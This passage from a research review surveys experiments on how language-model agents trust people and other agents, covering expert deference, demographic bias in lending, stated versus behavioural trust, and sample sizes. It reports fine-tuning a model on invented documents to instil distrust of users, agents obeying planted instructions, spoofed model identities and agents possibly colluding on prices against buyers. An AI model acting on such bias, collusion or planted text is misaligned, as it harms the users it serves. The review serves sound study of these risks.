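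The first two columns of figures show how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine advisers recommended it. The other two show how often a model changed to the human's answer rather than the language model's when it abandoned the answer it had given without advice.

| Type of question | Wrong with nine experts | Wrong with nine language models | Changed towards a human expert | Changed towards a human friend |
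|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short texts | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Several-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgements | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

The models thus deferred to supposed expertise, not to people in general. In the first experiment, friends had about as much influence as other models, and in the second they had less. Neither had much influence on answers to the questions about short texts, which the models got wrong 10 to 12% of the time without any advice. In the second experiment, the models changed their answers on only 4 to 13% of questions.

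Deferring to an expert is a sensible default for an agent that knows nothing else about its advisers. But in this experiment, only a phrase in the prompt identified the experts, and a seller's agent can write that phrase too. The models also had no chance to learn from the questions that the experts were right only half the time. In Chen's password game, the models could learn from a partner's record, and most did.

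### Expectations about people and AI partners

A model's response to a partner also depends on how the prompt describes that partner's character and background. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google, and gave similar tasks to 1,000 people. The tasks were to rate a manager, lend money to a business owner, donate to a charity's founder, join a guided trip and hire a babysitter. The descriptions varied the partner's competence, benevolence, integrity, age, gender and religion.

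Models and people both trusted a competent and honest person more, but the models reacted more strongly. Describing a manager as competent rather than incompetent raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.6 points and people's by 1.6. The models also judged competence, kindness and honesty more separately, while people who thought a person competent tended to think them kind and honest as well.

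Irrelevant personal details also affected the models' judgments, mainly when money was involved. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. They recommended lending between $2,000 and $14,000 more to a Jewish applicant, depending on the model. People showed weaker and less consistent biases. A shop's agent may therefore offer a buyer different terms because of a detail in the buyer's profile, so agents have a reason to withhold information about their owners as well as their models.

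The comparison between models and people has limits. The models' answers would look more consistent in any case, because each model answered many times from the same description, while the people differed from one another. Both groups also rated a person's qualities and decided how much to trust that person in the same session, which may have strengthened the link between the ratings and the trust decisions.

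In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) investigated where such expectations might come from. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum discussions about people who use AI assistants. One set described users who mostly want to help others, and the other described users who mostly want to exploit them. Both sets had the same tasks and settings.

The copies then played a trust game as the first player and could send up to $10. The other player could be a person, a user of AI assistants or an AI agent. In some versions, a random device determined how much of the tripled money was returned. The table shows the average amount sent after the model had read a record of ten past exchanges.

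| Partner | Past returns | Copy that read about helpful users | Copy that read about exploitative users |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person | Very low | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device | Very low | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The second copy sent an AI-assistant user about half as much as it sent a person with the same generous record. When asked separately, both copies expected such a user to return about $15 if they sent the full $10. The second copy kept most of its money even though it expected to gain by sending it. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, its willingness to take a risk did not simply follow from what it expected the partner to do.

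It sent the random device $7.2, which also shows that it did not distrust every partner with a poor record. If the aim was to earn money, sending the person almost nothing was a better response than sending the device that much. But the money the device kept went to another participant, so some of the $7.2 may have been a gift.

When the copies had no record of a partner, the first expected more money back than the second from all three kinds of partner. It also sent more to people and AI-assistant users, but the two copies differed less in how much they sent to AI agents. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second model, OLMo, though not in every test. After training on the helpful users, OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.4, compared with $1.1 after the other training, but it expected slightly less back.

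These copies had special training, so the amounts do not show what ordinary models think of people, but they do show that a model can learn to distrust a group from text about that group. Beliefs about users shifted even when hostile documents made up 1% of the training text. News reports of cheating by one provider's agents might create similar distrust of that provider's models, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

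### Who needs the label, and when

These experiments are a reason for people who base trust on origin to keep the name of a partner's model out of their agent's prompt, even if the operator knows it. The operator's software could look up the model behind a seller's agent and apply a rule, such as paying only through escrow if that model often obeys planted instructions. The shopping agent would be told to use escrow but not why. A log that investigators can open later is enough for accountability. The drawback is that the agent cannot use knowledge of the model to handle a problem that the rule's author did not foresee.

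Hiding labels is easiest when one owner runs all the agents and controls what they see. A marketplace could also hide them. On the open internet, there may be no orchestrator controlling both agents, and the seller's agent can claim to be any model. The buyer's software could verify a signed credential outside the model and remove identity claims from the seller's messages, but it would probably miss some of those claims.

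Supporters of reputation face another problem, which is that two partners with the same record may be treated differently. Kumar and colleagues still found substantial differences between their two copies when a person's record was marked as platform-verified. More accurate ratings would not correct this. An operator could test for it before deployment by giving the agent identical records and offers under different labels, as the experimenters did, and checking whether its decisions change.

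Withholding a partner's identity affects checking least, since a checker can usually examine a price, a program or a report without knowing who produced it. Attestation can establish that a model label is true, but an agent may still overreact to it, as it does to false labels.

An agent's willingness to cooperate with its own kind does not support any of these views. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents sided with peers that shared only a colour with them, and most of the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment cooperated because they expected to earn more. Neither behaviour shows that an agent would deal fairly with a buyer. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may also collude against users or other people. If two laptop sellers use the same model, for example, each agent might keep its price high because it expects the other to do the same, and the buyer would pay more.

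## What can studies of trust show?

Researchers have to infer trust from what a study records, such as the sum a player sends in a trust game, and each measure has its own possible explanations other than trust.

| Measure | What it records | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How much trust a person or model states | Politeness, or the wording of the questions |
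| Money sent in a trust game | How much the truster puts at risk | Generosity, or a liking for risk |
| Choice of partner | Which candidate the truster prefers | The lack of a better candidate, or the order in which they appear |
| Taking advice | Whether an answer changes after advice | A good argument, doubt about the first answer, or obedience to the prompt |
| Reduced checking | How many checks the truster gives up | A wish to save money, or haste |

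A well-chosen comparison can rule out some of these alternatives. In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022), Johnson and Obradovich tested whether a liking for risk could explain choices in a trust game. Text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, could take a fixed payment or let the experimenter choose a payment between nothing and three times that amount. In a matching gamble, chance determined the uncertain payment instead. When the prompt presented the payments as real, the model chose the uncertain option in 103 of 110 trust games but in none of 110 gambles, so a general liking for risk can't explain its choices.

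Chen's memoryless copies do the same for differences in general caution. Chen also argues that a model acting only to save coins would have checked less regardless of its partner's record, and the models did not do that. This rules out saving coins as the whole explanation, but not general confidence in the team.

A questionnaire can also combine several attitudes into one score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI on 1,485 people, who rated both trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. Its designers intended a single scale, but the answers fitted two scales better, one for trust and one for distrust. For example, a buyer who knows nothing about a seller's agent may neither trust nor distrust it much.

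### Three ways to build trust, and three ways to measure it

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) applied several measures of trust to the same three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In every test, the truster and its partner were copies of the same model. The final version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI.

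The researchers tried to build trust in three ways:

- The partner made small talk with the truster for three turns. Eight versions varied its style, for example by adding humour or compliments.
- The researchers inserted one of six ready-made friendly conversations.
- The truster's system prompt described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. There were five versions, each used with and without small talk.

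This makes 24 versions in total. They gave the truster almost no evidence of how reliable its partner was.

The explicit measure of trust was a questionnaire that psychologists designed for couples, with 18 questions about dependability, faith and predictability. The partner itself asked the questions, such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?" For the next measure, the truster played 36 investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. The last and most implicit measure was persuasion. The partner argued against the truster's usual answer to 434 contentious questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians, and the researchers counted how often the answer changed. The arguments were the same in all 24 versions.

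Each score is the change from the model's behaviour without any trust-building. Averaged over the three models, small talk raised stated faith by 7 to 15 points out of 100, depending on the version, and made the models change their answers to the contentious questions 16 to 18 percentage points more often. But the share of a $1,000 budget that they invested fell by as much as 10 points in some versions and rose by as much as 4 in others. In one version, where the system prompt called the partner a trusted confidant before the small talk, stated faith rose by 12 points while the share invested from a $100,000 budget fell by 13.

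The table shows the correlations, across the 24 versions, between effects on the questionnaire and effects on the other measures. A negative figure means versions that raised stated trust more tended to raise the other measure less, or to lower it.

| Questionnaire scale | Invests from $10 | Invests from $1,000 | Invests from $100,000 | Changes answer: contentious questions | Changes answer: politicians |
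|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependability | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Faith | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Predictability | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

Buyl and colleagues describe these correlations as small to strongly negative, and conclude that asking models about their trust may be deceptive. The data support that conclusion better than they support a real negative relationship. With 24 versions, only the correlations of −0.54 and −0.42 would be statistically significant on their own, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 comparisons. Also, if a model already gave the most trusting answer before any trust-building, its answer could only become less trusting.

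Results from the investment games did not match those from the persuasion tests either (correlations ran from −0.04 to −0.26), so replacing the questionnaire with just any behavioural measure won't fix the problem. The measure has to resemble the decision of interest, so an experiment about deposits should involve paying deposits.

Buyl and colleagues also conclude that models do not trust a partner more simply because they know it is an AI. That fits the persuasion results, where a system prompt that only identified the partner as an AI raised the rate at which models changed their answers by about 1 point. But the same prompt raised investment from the $10 and $1,000 budgets by about 12 points.

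### Why stated trust is poor evidence

A model's statement about trust and its later decision are answers to two different prompts, so they may not agree. When a friendly partner asks whether the model finds it dependable, the model may say yes out of politeness. Buyl and colleagues suspect that stated trust comes largely from such social cues and from sycophancy, the tendency of models to give answers that please the other side. In a decision about $1,000, the model can respond to other factors, such as the size of the possible loss.

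*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) also found that models' choices didn't match the trust they stated. Eight models from 2024 rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks. All eight gave the expert a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. The models then saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and had to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models bet on the algorithm too often, even when it had the worse record. When both predictors were labelled "algorithm", the models as a group had no consistent preference.

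*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found the same problem with personality questionnaires: the traits models report rarely predict what they do in tasks. One possible reason is that the questionnaires were written for humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) instead used questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too often. The models' answers still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

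Narrower questions can predict behavior better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task and then gave them that task in the same conversation. Across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, the correlation between stated intentions and behavior averaged 0.40, about as high as for people. It varied widely between models, even those from the same provider. Over all the tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

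However, the model's earlier answer was still in its context when it acted, so the answer may have influenced the behaviour it predicted. When the task came in a new conversation, the link between answer and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but partly remained for honesty. An owner who asks a shopping agent whether it would pay a stranger's deposit therefore learns little about whether it will pay one when a friendly seller asks in a later conversation.

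### From the laboratory to a real purchase

Using a scripted partner makes an experiment easier to interpret, but a scripted partner can't exploit trust. A dishonest seller could wait until an agent stopped checking and then cheat, which Chen's scripted player could not do. An agent that did well in Chen's game by checking less might therefore do badly against such a seller.

The stakes are also unlike those of a real purchase. A person has reason to care whether an experimenter will really pay, but a model gets only a sentence about payment, so "real" and "hypothetical" stakes are just two wordings of its prompt. The wording still affected text-davinci-003, whose trusting choices fell from 103 to 26 out of 110 when the prompt called the payment hypothetical. After Johnson and Obradovich made the wording more uniform and automated the questions, the drop was smaller, from 77 to 45. A better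 test for a shopping agent would give it instructions from its owner and an account with real money that the owner could lose.

Results about models can also go out of date before they are published, so they may not predict how newer agents behave. Bo and colleagues repeated their 2024 experiment in January 2026 with six newer models. The average gap in stated trust between the algorithm and the expert had nearly vanished, and the newer models now rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. They were also better than the older models at betting on the more accurate predictor.

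Few of these studies can show whether trust depends on the provider. Buyl and colleagues paired each model only with itself, and the experiments with people mostly compared "AI" with "human". A survey about trust in companies measures attitudes towards a brand, not reliance on a particular agent.

### What sample size buys

In Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments, groups without labels succeeded 96% of the time and groups with labels 81%. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition to detect such a difference is

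*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With rates of 0.96 and 0.81, *n* is about 67.

Del Giudice and colleagues ran each configuration 50 times. With that many runs, a test of a single configuration would detect this difference about two times in three, although their averages combine several configurations and so rest on more runs. Most of Chen's conditions had ten runs each. The expected result would then be about ten successes against eight, which could easily be chance. If labels lowered success by only half as much, from 96% to 88.5%, detecting the drop would take about 196 runs per condition.

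These must be separate runs. Twenty-five agents that exchange messages in one group influence one another, so for this purpose they count as one observation. More runs don't make the models more varied. A thousand games with GPT-5.1 would give a precise estimate for that model but wouldn't show how its successor behaves.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Whether people trust an AI system, whether it deserves their trust, and whether they are better off for trusting it each need a separate test. It is easy to mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the other two.

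An experimenter can test whether people trust a system by varying what those people see and recording how much they rely on the system. Whether it deserves trust depends on its conduct, which a tester can assess without studying anyone's trust in it, by measuring how often it fails, including when it could gain by cheating. In Jiang and colleagues' study, unlabelled bots deserved more trust than they got. Buyl and colleagues found that small talk raised stated trust in a partner that had done nothing to earn it.

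*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it (*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, 2022). An experimenter can test this by making the system less reliable without changing its name or manner. If people rely on it as much as before, something other than its reliability is producing their trust.

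Even warranted trust doesn't always improve the outcome. Suppose a laptop seller keeps one $100 deposit in twenty, which costs buyers $5 on average. If a local shop sells the same laptop for $2 more and takes no deposit, buyers who trust the seller end up $3 worse off on average than those who use the shop. To measure how trust affects outcomes, an experimenter has to randomly assign some trusters to accept the work and others to check it. Chen's comparison of earnings could not show this effect, because the models differed in other ways besides how much they checked. Assigning different amounts of checking to the same model would show whether checking affected earnings.

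### A study that could compare the three views

An experiment could directly compare the effects of origin, record and checks on trust by varying all three at once. Bo and colleagues came close by varying a label and a record independently, but their labels distinguished humans from algorithms, and the models could not pay for a check.

Suppose that people and AI agents buy laptop comparisons from a partner. The partner runs on model A, which gets 5% of comparisons wrong, or on model B from another provider, which gets 20% wrong. Each error costs the truster $20. The study varies four things:

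- the model that really does the work: A or B
- the name the truster sees: none, the true one or the other model's
- the record the truster sees: none, the partner's last 20 jobs or 20 jobs by the other model, as if the operator had since replaced it
- the price of a check that catches every error: $0.20 or $2

A $2 check is worth paying for only if the chance of an error is above 10%, so the truster should accept A's work and check B's. The table shows the average cost per comparison for an ideal truster who knows both error rates, meets A and B equally often and believes whatever it sees.

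| What the truster sees | Cost if it is accurate | Cost if it belongs to the other model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | $2.00 | – |
| The model's name | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| A record of 20 jobs | $1.70 | $2.70 |

A name saves $0.50 if it is true and loses $1 if it is false, so names are worth having only if fewer than a third are false. When a check costs $0.20, the ideal truster checks everything, whatever it sees, and so always pays $0.20.

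If trust should rest on a system's origin, knowing the provider's true name should help real people and AI agents most when checks take a lot of resources, and a track record should add little once they know that name. False names would do harm, but supporters of this view could reply that this is why names need to be verified.

Supporters of reputation would expect the opposite, because a buyer who reads "model B" may not know how often B gets comparisons wrong, while a record shows this. On this view, real trusters should do better with an accurate record than with a true name, and even a false name should barely affect those who have the record. Outdated records are the hardest test for this view.

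People who favour checks predict that cheaper checks will save more than any name or record, and that false information will then do no harm. Calculations already support this prediction for an ideal truster, but we don't yet know whether real trusters would buy a 20-cent check after seeing a famous name or a good record. If they skip it, checks will protect them only if software makes checking compulsory.

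The trusters should include people and several releases of models from several providers, and some should fill in a questionnaire afterwards. If trusters check about half the time, detecting a 15-point difference between two of the name conditions would take about 170 people per condition, or 510 in all. Testing whether a record reduces the effect of a name by 15 points would take about 3,100 people, fewer than the 3,552 whom Dvorak and colleagues recruited. Agents could repeat the task for much less money, and researchers could rerun the study whenever a provider replaces a model.
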